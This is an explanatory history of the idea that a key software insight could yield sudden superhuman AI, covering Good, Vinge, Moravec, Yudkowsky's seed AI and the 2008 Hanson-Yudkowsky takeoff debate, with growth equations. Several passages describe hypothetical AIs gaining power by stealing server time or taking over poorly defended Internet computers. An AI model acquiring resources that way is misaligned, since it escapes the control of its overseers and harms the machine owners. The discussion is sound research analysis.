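# The idea that a key insight would produce sudden superhuman AI on existing computers

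## What the view claims and where it came from, 1965 to 2007

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Researchers have disagreed for decades about what prevents anyone from building it. One answer, common in early writing on the dangers of AI, is that computers are already fast enough, or nearly so, but nobody knows what program to run on them. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that they suspected AI to be "primarily a software problem that will require new insight". They were writing for the Singularity Institute, a small research nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had helped found in 2000.

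In the usual scenario, a few programmers work out how general intelligence operates, write the program, and start it on machines they own or rent. At first its work is poor. Then it becomes competent at programming, including programming AI, and starts improving its own code. The improved version finds further improvements. This loop, in which an AI improves the methods it uses to make further improvements, is called recursive self-improvement. Weeks or hours later, the program is a superintelligence, far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and no rival has had time to copy it. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes a version in which the AI makes its early gains by rewriting its software and by buying or stealing time on other people's servers, so it can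 grow a great deal before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

### Four claims in one story

That story contains four claims, and a person can accept any one of them while doubting the rest. The first is that only a few general insights are missing, and that each takes little code to write down once it is known. The second is that existing hardware is sufficient. The third is that once a program gets near the human level, its capability rises suddenly, over hours to months rather than years or decades. The fourth, which the later literature calls locality, is that one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world combined.

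Progress towards AGI could be gradual even if existing hardware is sufficient. Suppose intelligence consists of ten thousand separate skills, each needing its own program. A good desktop computer could in principle run an AGI, but people would have to write the programs one by one, which would take a long time.

Or suppose that a single insight is missing, and the program built on it needs a machine costing a hundred billion dollars. A clever student could explain the idea in an afternoon, but a government or very large company would spend a decade building the machine in public view.

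A sudden rise doesn't require a great insight. Thousands of engineers might spend forty years building AI systems in enormous data centers until the systems can take over the engineering, and progress then speeds up sharply. If five rival companies reach that point in the same month, the jump is sudden but not local. A local advantage can also build slowly, for instance if one state controls the supply of advanced chips and widens its lead over thirty years.

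The four claims support each other somewhat, which is probably why they so often appear together. A small team has a better chance of finding a small idea than a large one. Hardware that is already widespread removes the slow step between having the idea and using it. A rise that takes a week leaves rivals no time to react. But the links are weak. If the idea is small enough for five people to find, one of them could also easily leak it.

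### Creating a mind and running it, designing it and filling it

The claim about hardware is ambiguous because an AI system can need vastly different amounts of computation to train and to run. Computer scientists measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Most current AI systems learn what they know in a long preparatory run called training. The computation this takes is the training compute, and the computation needed to use the finished model afterwards is the running compute.

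Suppose training a certain AGI takes 10^25 FLOP, and running one copy at human speed takes 10^14 FLOP per second. A machine that does 10^14 FLOP per second could run the finished AGI, but would need 10^11 seconds, a little over 3,000 years, to train it. To finish training in a hundred days, a company would need more than eleven thousand such machines, which could then run more than eleven thousand copies. Showing that AGI could run on a laptop is therefore weak evidence that somebody with a laptop could create one. Early writers seldom drew this distinction, understandably, since there would be no large training computation if programmers wrote a mind by hand.

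A similar gap separates architecture from content. Architecture is the general design of a mind or learning system, apart from anything it has learned. Content is the particular knowledge, skills and data it holds. For humans the gap is large. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, puts the DNA that specifies a human being at 750 megabytes. The genome doesn't contain knowledge such as French or bookkeeping, which people acquire over decades, mostly from other people.

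An insight could supply most of AGI if AGI is chiefly a matter of architecture, and the program could then learn the rest quickly. But if AGI is chiefly a matter of content, no insight can replace the work of gathering that content, whether by typing in common-sense knowledge by hand, as the Cyc project did, or by using a great deal of training compute.

### An explosion that needed expensive machines

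The claim about pace is much older than the claim about hardware. Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that an "explosion" will clearly occur once a machine is good enough to design a better one. His more widely quoted version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

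Good's argument is short and relies heavily on the word "unquestionably". The ability to design a better machine doesn't determine how much better that machine will be, or how long the next improvement will take. A post from CITP, Princeton's center for technology policy, considers a case in which designing machines resembles playing chess, where each further gain requires more computing than the last. Under that assumption, machine intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly, and there is no intelligence explosion. Good offered no measurement to rule this out. The closest the 1965 paper comes is a guess about cost. Good thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost".

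Good had highly unusual hardware in mind. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating a whole brain would cost about $100 billion. Good thought £100 million was about the most that anyone would put up, and that even this might be hard to raise without building the machine first. At the exchange rate of the time, £100 million would have covered roughly 0.3 percent of the cost.

Good also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be a new kind of computer, one that was "ultraparallel". He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, and perhaps to be a million times faster than the brain in this respect. But a computer of that era did one thing at a time, while the five billion neurons of the human cortex, each with thousands of connections, work all at once. He imagined the machine as a vast artificial neural network whose units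 communicated through tiny radio transmitters. He came closest to saying that ordinary hardware might be enough when he noted that neurons are unreliable, so the brain may use much of its activity for redundancy, and a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations.

Good's view of the role of ideas is less clear. He proposed a theory of how the brain stores meaning, so theory clearly mattered to him. But he didn't expect the designers to solve every problem of meaning themselves. Given the right parameters, and with senses and limbs attached, the network would learn from reward and punishment much as a child does. A person learns at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and Good reckoned that machines of the 1960s could already store that many. But they couldn't recall the right one at the right moment, which again called for parallel hardware. Good thought it more likely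 than not that all this would happen within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, adopted the idea of an intelligence explosion and predicted when it would happen. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and Vinge said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because familiar ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it. By his own account, he based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. AI was only one of several routes he considered. Computer networks might also "wake up", people might merge with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. Hardware mattered to all of these routes except the last.

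Vinge's brief remarks on software matter more for the later debate than the dates do. He thought it possible, though far-fetched, that somebody would build a human-equivalent mind on weaker hardware by letting it think very slowly. He thought it more likely that the software would be tricky, with many false starts, and that self-aware machines would come only after hardware "substantially more powerful than humans' natural equipment". In that case, hardware would pass the level of the brain and keep improving for some years before the software worked, so the program would have surplus computing power to use from the start. Later writers called this surplus a hardware overhang. It gives one reason to expect an abrupt takeoff without assuming that the missing idea is small.

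Vinge expected the change to be abrupt. The breakthrough might surprise even the people responsible, who in the essay protest that "We were just tweaking some parameters". The post-human era would follow a month or two later, or a day or two. Vinge acknowledged that this expectation rested on an analogy with the rise of humankind. The hardware requirements were also uncertain. According to Vinge, some participants at a 1992 workshop thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If the second group was right, Vinge wrote, the Singularity might never come, because hardware progress would stall first. Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005) still assumed that exponential growth in hardware would continue at least long enough to create our successors.

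Other forecasters relied even more on the trend in computing power. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *Mind Children* (1988) how much computing it would take to do the work of the human retina, scaled the figure up to the whole brain, and arrived at about ten trillion operations per second. Moravec expected a supercomputer to reach that level by 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, used a higher figure of about 10^16 calculations per second in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and dated human-level AI to 2029 and the Singularity to 2045. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that the US government was paying $94 million for a machine that did three trillion operations per second. Bostrom concluded that even massive extra funding would add little speed in the short term, and that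 larger gains would come with time through Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power per dollar. These forecasts all leave little for a brilliant small team to do, because the date follows from a publicly known trend and the necessary computers would by then be on sale to everyone.

### Seed AI and the shrinking project

Yudkowsky approached the problem through software. In September 1998, he announced a half-finished, book-length design for a "seed AI" in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky 1998). A Foresight Institute notice of a later edition defines a seed AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code. It starts well below the human level, hence "seed", and gets the rest of the way partly by redesigning itself.

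In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) rejected the notion that AI was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. He planned to release the core design as open-source software, as the programmers of Linux had done, and to let a whole industry grow up around it. He compared this design, or architecture, to the protocols underneath the World Wide Web, and the content to everything people had put on the web since. A few people could write the protocols, but the content would need contributors around the world. Yudkowsky later became known for betting on architecture, but this early plan left a large share of the work to content.

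The hardware was large as well. In *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, a June 1999 message to a futurist mailing list, Yudkowsky worried about ensuring there would be "an Internet capable of running it". The published plan called for running the final program on rented supercomputers instead of spreading it over the Internet, because a public effort of that kind would invite protest and regulation. The motive was political, so the change doesn't show that Yudkowsky had come to think less computing was necessary.

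That December IBM announced Blue Gene, a supercomputer for studying protein folding, with a target of a quadrillion operations per second. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Blue Gene*, replied that any half-decent seed AI should be able to adapt its own software to such a machine. He thought the trouble would come earlier, if the programmers couldn't get the seed to rewrite low-level code on the computers they had, or, worse, "if we can't develop the seed architecture without the hardware". Nobody was yet talking about training compute in the modern sense, but this is recognizably the same worry that making an AI might take more computing power than running it.

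Yudkowsky then scaled the project down. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the Singularity Institute was founded, he declared much of the document obsolete. A private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages, and an AI industry might turn out to be unnecessary. He gave as his reason that a better understanding of seed AI might allow the work to go ahead "using fewer resources than previously thought". The open-source plan remained as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

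The small team became part of the view at this point, on the basis of design work on paper. *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, a long document of 2001, set out the theory. That August, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) listed the first things a working system would have to achieve. Its parts would first work in isolation, then all work together to produce one "choreographed" thought, with the programmers arranging every step in advance. Those goals had not yet been met. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which took its theory of AI from *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, still said AIs might pass far beyond the human level, and very quickly by human standards. The reasons included self-improvement, the speed of transistors relative to neurons, and the ability to add more computing power, so hardware remained part of the argument.

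Some readers at the time thought that the plan badly underestimated the hardware it would need. Eugene Leitl (2001), in *Re: PROJ: Flare*, a message about the programming language that Yudkowsky wanted for the project, predicted that the seed of a superintelligence would be a number-crunching job that needed a lot of computing power even by the standards of hardware a decade away. Leitl argued that thinking well enough to rewrite oneself takes far more computation than theorem proving or chess. The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss gave the plainest early statement of the opposing view, that hardware was no obstacle. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, held that general intelligence needs a limited number of tightly integrated components, that a system with the right design would acquire its knowledge by learning, and that the hardware and software of the day were adequate.

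### Why the rise might be sudden

Yudkowsky's fullest early argument appears in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, written in 2002 for the same planned volume as Voss's chapter and published in 2007. It fits the phrase "key insight" poorly. Yudkowsky blames much of AI's record of failure on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle will explain all of intelligence. He describes intelligence as a system of many specialized parts that depend on each other. On this account, the field lacked a large and difficult body of understanding. That is still a software problem, and one team could still solve it before anyone else does.

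Yudkowsky also acknowledged in the paper that if each signal across a synapse (a connection between neurons) counts as about one arithmetic operation, the brain's raw power is "enormously in excess of any current supercomputer". The paper's figures of 10^14 synapses and a top rate of 200 signals per second give a maximum of 2 × 10^16 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator, did about 3.6 × 10^13, less than a five-hundredth of that. Yudkowsky weighed this shortfall against the advantages of computers. Chips perform billions of sequential steps per second, while a neuron manages 200, and programs don't get bored. Computing power can also grow much faster than brains evolved. A project with an impressive result might attract the money for a bigger cluster and give its AI hundreds of times more computing power almost at once. The evolution of modern humans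 from their ape-like ancestors took five million years and raised the capacity of the prefrontal cortex about sixfold, while computing power grew by the same factor in 3.9 years under Moore's law.

The case for a sudden rise starts from a difference between two kinds of improvement. In human history the improver stays the same while the content grows: people accumulate knowledge, and the knowledge makes it easier to acquire more, but the brains doing the work are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement. In a seed AI the gains feed back into the improver, which he calls strong self-improvement, and the growth of human knowledge is then a poor guide to what happens. What matters is whether each step up the ladder brings enough new improvements into view to reach the next step. If it does, progress continues without the programmers. If it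 falls a little short, the AI uses up the improvements it can find and stops. (Yudkowsky and others later tried to put this into growth equations.)

The paper's claims are easy to overstate. It says that programmers will do nearly all the improving in the early stages, and that recursive self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin, or how fast it would go after that. The firmer claim is that AI won't stay at the human level, because it would be a strange coincidence if every avenue of progress closed at exactly the point evolution had reached. This is a strong argument against a permanent halt but a weaker one about speed, because an AI could improve without stopping and still take twenty years to pass through the human range.

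Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, observes that people think of intelligence as a scale running from the village idiot to Einstein. On a scale running from the amoeba to the human, that whole range is a small dot. An AI moving up the longer scale would look hopeless for years and then pass from village idiot to Einstein before anyone had got used to the idea. This picture is a good guide to AI progress only if engineers also find the distance between the idiot and Einstein short. The picture doesn't establish that they would, because programmers use different methods from the ones evolution used to cover that distance.

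In the chapter, Yudkowsky also replies to the forecasters who chart hardware progress. He argues that hardware gets the attention because it is easy to measure, while progress in understanding intelligence is hard to graph. He proposes that AI requires a minimum level of understanding rather than a minimum computer, and that this level falls as computers get better. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence through an enormous amount of trial and error, with no understanding. Whether existing hardware suffices therefore depends on how well researchers understand intelligence. A superb theory might work on the machines of 2006, and a crude method might work on much larger ones. Yudkowsky has a low opinion of crude methods, and compares the early hopes for neural networks trained by backpropagation (a procedure that adjusts a network's connections to reduce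 its errors) to alchemy. But he doesn't rule them out. One route to catastrophe he describes is an AI that results from researchers accumulating algorithms that happen to work, without deeply understanding how the combined system works.

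## The 2008 case for a sudden takeoff

In late 2008 Yudkowsky defended his views on takeoff against Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Both wrote for the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where they answered each other for about a month, sometimes daily. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a book that collects the posts and many of the comments. "Foom" was their word for AI improving its own capabilities very quickly. Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and he understood Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10 percent.

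Yudkowsky made most of his argument that a takeoff could be sudden in four posts between 24 November and 2 December.

### Chain reactions

The first post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, describes ways steady effort can produce a sudden result. In a cascade, one development makes a different one possible. Farming produced surplus food, which supported cities and specialized trades, and people in cities invented writing. Yudkowsky thought something similar had happened as apes evolved into humans. In his view, natural selection kept the same pace, but each useful change to the brain put another within reach. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. Insights can lead to other insights, but repeating Newton's steps won't produce a second calculus twice as powerful as the first.

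A cycle is a process whose output becomes its own input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The reaction dies away if each split causes fewer than one more on average, but if it causes even slightly more than one, the reaction grows until something stops it. Fermi calculated that the reaction would be able to sustain itself once the team added the fifty-seventh layer, though anyone who had only watched the first fifty-six would have expected very little from the next. Once the team had pulled the last control rod out far enough, each split caused an average of 1.0006 more, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes.

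The comparison is to a single nuclear pile going from nearly inert to very active as people add material. It is easy to confuse with the leap from ordinary explosives to the atomic bomb, but the research group AI Impacts points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the two are unrelated. By analogy, extra intelligence might do little until it reached a critical level, after which improvements would set off further improvements. A commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* complained that the Fermi story established nothing Hanson would have disputed. The complaint is fair, because the fact that some processes have thresholds doesn't show whether AI is one of them.

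Crossing a threshold also doesn't determine how fast the growth that follows will be. At a factor of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds of splitting. In Fermi's pile those rounds took two minutes, slow enough for him to control the reaction by hand, because it depended partly on neutrons that emerged late, as the fragments decayed. Yudkowsky noted in a later post that output can double in a tenth of a second at the same factor in a mass of plutonium that doesn't need the late neutrons to sustain its reaction. That reaction is 1,200 times as fast as the one in Fermi's pile.

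### Programs that work on themselves

In "Recursion, Magic", Yudkowsky considered why, if feedback is so powerful, existing programs that work on themselves hadn't taken off. An optimizing compiler translates other programs into fast machine code, and a programmer can run it on its own source code. The compiler then runs faster, but the code it produces is no better. Even if we generously assume that a faster compiler finds proportionally more improvements in the time allowed, a first gain of 20 percent grows to 24 percent on the next pass, then 24.8 percent, and never exceeds 25 percent.

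Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, came closer. It worked by rules of thumb, and some of its rules could modify other rules, or themselves. It became champion at a war game called *Traveller* without ever having played a human, but its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat helped by pruning its rules. Yudkowsky's diagnosis was that Eurisko changed itself either blindly or by simple procedures, with no understanding of which changes were worth trying.

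Hanson had asked a similar question about the team led by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed that a team should build computer tools that would help it build better tools. His team spent years doing so and didn't take over anything. Yudkowsky replied that such tools gave perhaps a 10 percent advantage in making further tools, and humans still had to do the rest. He said the outcome might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson doubted that computers gave modern office workers only a 10 percent advantage over those of 1950. Yudkowsky answered that only gains that go back into toolmaking can compound, so gains in office work weren't relevant.

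"Recursive Self-Improvement" explains what he thought Engelbart and Eurisko had lacked. Natural selection built the human brain, which came up with methods such as science. Those methods produce knowledge, which people use to build a bridge. The later steps in this chain change the brain very little. Suppose that somebody asks a sufficiently capable AI to write a better procedure for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI uses such a procedure itself. It can install the new one and think better when it works on the next problem.

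Several readers objected that humanity was already improving itself, since farming feeds inventors and engineers use computers to design computers. Yudkowsky used "recursive self-improvement" only for a closed loop, in which the system being improved also does the improving. Suppose that Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, or were given computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that the number of transistors on a chip would double every nineteen months in the first case and every seventeen in the second, instead of every eighteen. But if the engineers themselves were software running on Intel's chips, faster chips would change the pace enormously. Writers still use the term in both the broad and the narrow sense. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even to cases where humans do almost all of the work.

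Yudkowsky offered no measurement, and said he was ready for someone at Intel to correct him. Hanson pointed to a chip expert, Jed Harris, who seemed to disagree. The disagreement matters because if chipmakers do rely heavily on their own latest chips, a strong feedback loop has been running for decades and has produced steady exponential growth instead of an explosion.

### The equation and the keyhole

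Yudkowsky put the difference into mathematics with an example about bonds. If a bond pays $10 a year and its owner spends the money, the total received after *t* years is *y = mt*, with *m* equal to 10. The total rises in a straight line. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, the rate of growth depends on the amount accumulated so far:

*dy/dt = my*

In *dy/dt = my*, the left side is the speed at which *y* is growing at a given moment. The solution is the compound-interest curve *y = e^(mt)*. The general recipe is to replace *y = f(t)*, the curve of progress when the improver stays the same, with *dy/dt = f(y)*. Yudkowsky offered these equations as a reason not to extend past trends into a future with a new feedback loop. He didn't think anyone could forecast a real AI by solving them.

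He also gave the case in which *y = t²* becomes *dy/dt = y²*. The general version is

*dy/dt = c·y^k*

Here *y* is the AI's capability, which starts at 1. The constant *c* sets how fast it grows at the start, and the exponent *k* says how strongly greater capability speeds up further growth. (Yudkowsky also used the letter *k* for the multiplication factor in the nuclear pile, which is a different quantity.) When *k* is 1 the solution is *y = e^(ct)*. For any other value it is

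*y = [1 + (1 − k)ct]^(1/(1 − k))*

Suppose *c* is 0.1, so capability is growing 10 percent a year when the AI takes over its own development. With *k* = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. With *k* = 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years, the second 11.7 and the third 16.6, so growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. With *k* = 2, the first three doublings take 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years, and capability reaches infinity after ten years. No machine can do that, so in practice growth would keep accelerating until something the equation leaves out, such as a physical limit, slowed it down.

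| *k* | First three doublings, *c* = 0.1 | Thousandfold rise, *c* = 0.1 | Thousandfold rise, *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6 years | 612 years | 6.1 years |
| 0.9 | 7.2, 7.7, 8.2 years | 100 years | 1 year |
| 1 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 years | 69 years | 8 months |
| 1.1 | 6.7, 6.2, 5.8 years | 50 years | 6 months |
| 2 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 years | 10 years | 5 weeks |

Yudkowsky argued that a closed loop of self-improvement should either stall, as Eurisko did, or accelerate explosively. Improvement at a rate in between would require an "exactly right" law of diminishing returns. His evidence was that progress had been steady or accelerating even without the loop. Natural selection had improved brains at a constant or rising rate, and human brains had then produced technology at an exponential rate or faster without themselves changing. An AI that could improve itself, he concluded,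 should progress faster still.

"Sustained Strong Recursion", which Yudkowsky posted a few days later, works through an extreme case. If computing speed doubles every eighteen months and the researchers themselves run on the computers, the second doubling takes nine months of calendar time and the third takes four and a half. The whole series adds up to three years. The equation is now *dy/dt = e^y*, which rises faster than any fixed power of *y*. Yudkowsky said that this was an illustration and that nothing like it was going to happen.

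The table shows no keyhole at *k* = 1. As *k* goes from 0.9 to 1.1, the time for a thousandfold rise at the lower value of *c* falls from 100 years to 50, with no sudden change along the way. Only curves with *k* above 1 reach infinity, but that difference may matter only far beyond the range anyone cares about. Nor does an AI with *k* well below 1 fizzle. Closing the loop can speed up growth even with returns of this kind, although Yudkowsky said it would make growth slower than before. For example, the curve *y = √t* becomes *dy/dt = √y*, whose solution, *t²/4*, overtakes the original after about two and a half units of time. Eurisko stalled for a different reason, which was that it ran out of changes it knew how to make. To represent that in the equation, *c* would have to fall to zero.

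A reader made a simpler objection to "Hard Takeoff", the last of the four posts. The constant *m* in *dy/dt = my* can take any value, and if it is small, growth is exponential but slow, without any special law of diminishing returns. The row for *k* = 1 shows this, since a thousandfold rise can take 69 years or eight months depending only on *c*.

In what amounts to an answer, Yudkowsky told another reader in the same discussion that the keyhole was the human timescale. Most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for people, and liveable temperatures seem normal to us only because we live in them. Similarly, he thought an AI's natural pace would probably be so slow that it looked stuck, or so fast that nobody could follow it. Elsewhere he wrote that a 2 GHz processor gets through about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, and he considered that whole range a narrow window.

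This argument is better than the one about diminishing returns, but it treats the AI's pace as if it were picked at random. Another commenter pointed out that human programmers would do all the improving in the early years, and that the AI would depend on the human economy for its hardware for some time after that. In that case, *c* starts at roughly the rate human engineers were already achieving. A sudden takeoff then requires either that *k* be well above 1 or that *c* jump when the AI takes over from people.

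The first possibility doesn't need a break in the curve. With *k* = 2 and *c* = 0.1, the first tenfold gain takes nine years, while the step from a hundredfold to a thousandfold takes 33 days. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a later assessment, takes a similar view of the 2008 posts as a whole. It argues that people were right to lose confidence in a discontinuous takeoff, but that many of the original arguments are sound and can also support a fast, continuous one.

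### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's evidence for strong returns came mostly from biology. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and is three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet by his figure the two species share 95 percent of their DNA. The human brain evolved within about five million years, after hundreds of millions of years of earlier brain evolution, and there is no sign that later improvements were harder to reach. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, for example, did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. If each increase in intelligence had required exponentially more neurons or exponentially more searching, progress should have slowed. Yudkowsky concluded that brain design does not reach diminishing returns before the human level, and he saw no reason for them to begin exactly there.

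In "Hard Takeoff" he used the same facts to make a different and more tentative claim, that general intelligence might have a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once somebody fits the last gear. He called this "only a light suggestion" and raised some of the objections himself. Five million years is long enough for many separate changes to add up. The decisive change might also have been one of motivation, such as greater curiosity, in which case AI developers wouldn't see a jump at the corresponding point.

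Hanson said a factor of four in brain size was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns, and asked whether any published research supported the claim. Yudkowsky didn't know of any. He did know that selection on brain-related genes had been stronger in the human line, though not a thousand times stronger, and he thought this was good enough for his purposes. A reader also objected that chimpanzees weren't being selected for intelligence. If conditions favored intelligence only among our ancestors, its rapid growth may reflect how strongly they favored it, which makes that growth weaker evidence that the improvements were easy to find.

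The argument is still good evidence that going from chimpanzee to human doesn't take a thousand times as much hardware. But it concerns natural selection, which makes small random changes and keeps the useful ones. An engineer might find the easiest improvements first and then slow down, even if evolution never did. Yudkowsky mocked this as a fairy tale because the returns would have to diminish in exactly the right way to give a smooth takeoff, but the table shows that they wouldn't have to be nearly so exact.

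Yudkowsky also expected easy progress beyond the human level because human thinking has so many visible flaws. Scientists follow false leads and cling to silly ideas, and he estimated that correcting such flaws would speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that noticing a flaw doesn't require knowing how to build the thing, since he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

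### Three ways the pace could jump

The other arguments in "Hard Takeoff" give reasons why *c* might rise abruptly. One is a sudden gain in computing resources. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors, improving so slowly that the changes it already has in mind will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the Internet, or finds profitable work and rents more machines. He supposed, pessimistically, that ten thousand times as much computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast, which would cut the fifty years to five. Any later improvement to the code would also be worth more, because the code would be running on ten thousand times as much hardware.

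Five years is a great deal less than fifty, but it isn't sudden, so the extra hardware needs help from strong feedback. It also needs an AI that can use it well. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't fear Cyc, Lenat's hand-typed database of common sense, on a computer the size of the Moon. In 2002 Yudkowsky had already contrasted the slow growth of the human brain with the fast growth of computing power. The scenario makes that contrast starker, because a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. (If the software comes late, more of that hardware will already be there.)

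Another possible jump comes from the speed of chips. A processor of 2008 performed two billion steps per second, one after another, which is twenty million times the rate at which a neuron fires, at best about a hundred times per second. Neuroscientists infer from this low firing rate that whatever the brain does within a second must take fewer than about a hundred successive steps, with vast numbers of neurons working in parallel. Yudkowsky suspected that most of this parallel activity compensated for slow neurons, and that much of it amounted to looking up stored answers. If so, a well-designed program running on a medium-sized cluster of computers might think much faster than a person, even if the cluster had less total computing power than a brain.

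In the comments on another post he went further, making one of the boldest claims that existing hardware is enough. He guessed that somebody could build a mind of roughly human ability on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, and called this a rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it".

The ratio of twenty million between processor and neural speeds doesn't by itself support a sudden takeoff, because a processor step and a neural step do very different amounts of work. Yudkowsky's own earlier figures gave the brain a maximum of 2 × 10^16 signals per second. A single 2 GHz processor doing one operation per step would need 10^7 seconds, almost four months, to process one second of that activity. Chips have an advantage only if intelligent thought needs a tiny fraction of the operations the brain appears to perform. One commenter thought that plainly false and compared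 the brain to a graphics processor, which does a huge number of useful calculations in parallel. The participants couldn't settle the question because none of them knew the algorithm.

Yudkowsky expected the largest jump when an AI became able to do AI theory. It would have to be capable of rewriting *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, and not just its own code. At that point it could redesign everything about itself, including the principles its programmers had started from. He expected this ability to appear around the time the AI's general design approached the human level, though he warned that he didn't trust this intuition.

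A commenter observed that an AI would reach this threshold late, and that the world might have years or decades of warning while programmers built up its skills one by one. Another problem is that thousands of people could already do AI theory in 2008, and they hadn't caused an explosion. An AI as good as one of them would add only one researcher to the field. To cause an explosion, it would have to be much faster than a person, exist in a great many copies, or be able to modify its own mind far more easily than people can modify theirs. So the argument from AI theory depends on the earlier arguments about speed, hardware and the closed loop, and isn't independent support for them.

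In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky allowed that programmers with partial understanding might smoothly improve an AI to average human ability, if the AI couldn't handle changes to itself. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against his view to some degree. He ruled out two other outcomes. In one, an AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and stops there. In the other, programmers bring an AI through the human range and somewhat beyond it, and it continues to improve smoothly without gaining insight into its own workings or setting off an intelligence explosion.

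### Hanson's objections to the speed

Hanson also expected rapid change. In his reading of economic history, growth had sped up sharply three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and farming alone had raised the growth rate about a hundredfold. From this pattern he expected another transition sometime in the following century, which would take several years and leave the world economy growing a hundred to a thousand times faster. The economy was then doubling about every sixteen years, so it would come to double every two months at the lower figure and every six days at the higher. But he expected the whole economy to change together over several years, while Yudkowsky was talking about a single machine and a matter of weeks.

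Three past cases are a small sample, and the forecast works only if AI belongs in the same series. Yudkowsky thought it didn't. He said that treating human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI as one kind of event came very close to assuming the conclusion. He would compare the point when AI starts improving itself only with the origin of life.

Hanson had already made a sharper version of this objection in June 2008. If changes to the improver matter so much more than ordinary inventions, the largest accelerations in history should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson looked at five dramatic events in the fossil record and judged that perhaps two belonged to the second group and none to the first. Farming and industry seemed to have raised growth by about as much as the arrival of humans had. Writing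 appeared at roughly the same time as farming but could hardly have caused it, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was overinterpreting him, and that he hadn't thought of farming as a major innovation. He then explained farming as a way to support more human minds, which could invent more. That may well be right, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting the future. If an ordinary invention can have such a large effect by supporting more inventors, then changes to the improver aren't the only thing that matters, and history doesn't clearly show that they matter most. Hanson added that being able to alter one's own design is different from knowing which alterations would help. Yudkowsky agreed that Eurisko had the ability but not the knowledge.

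In "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's method. He wrote that new theories are easy to invent, so people should test new concepts on familiar cases before trusting them about the distant future. Hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking the concepts of growth economics against data, whereas Yudkowsky had developed his own concepts, which few others used. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have followed this rule before human intelligence appeared, using only ideas tested by then. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job.

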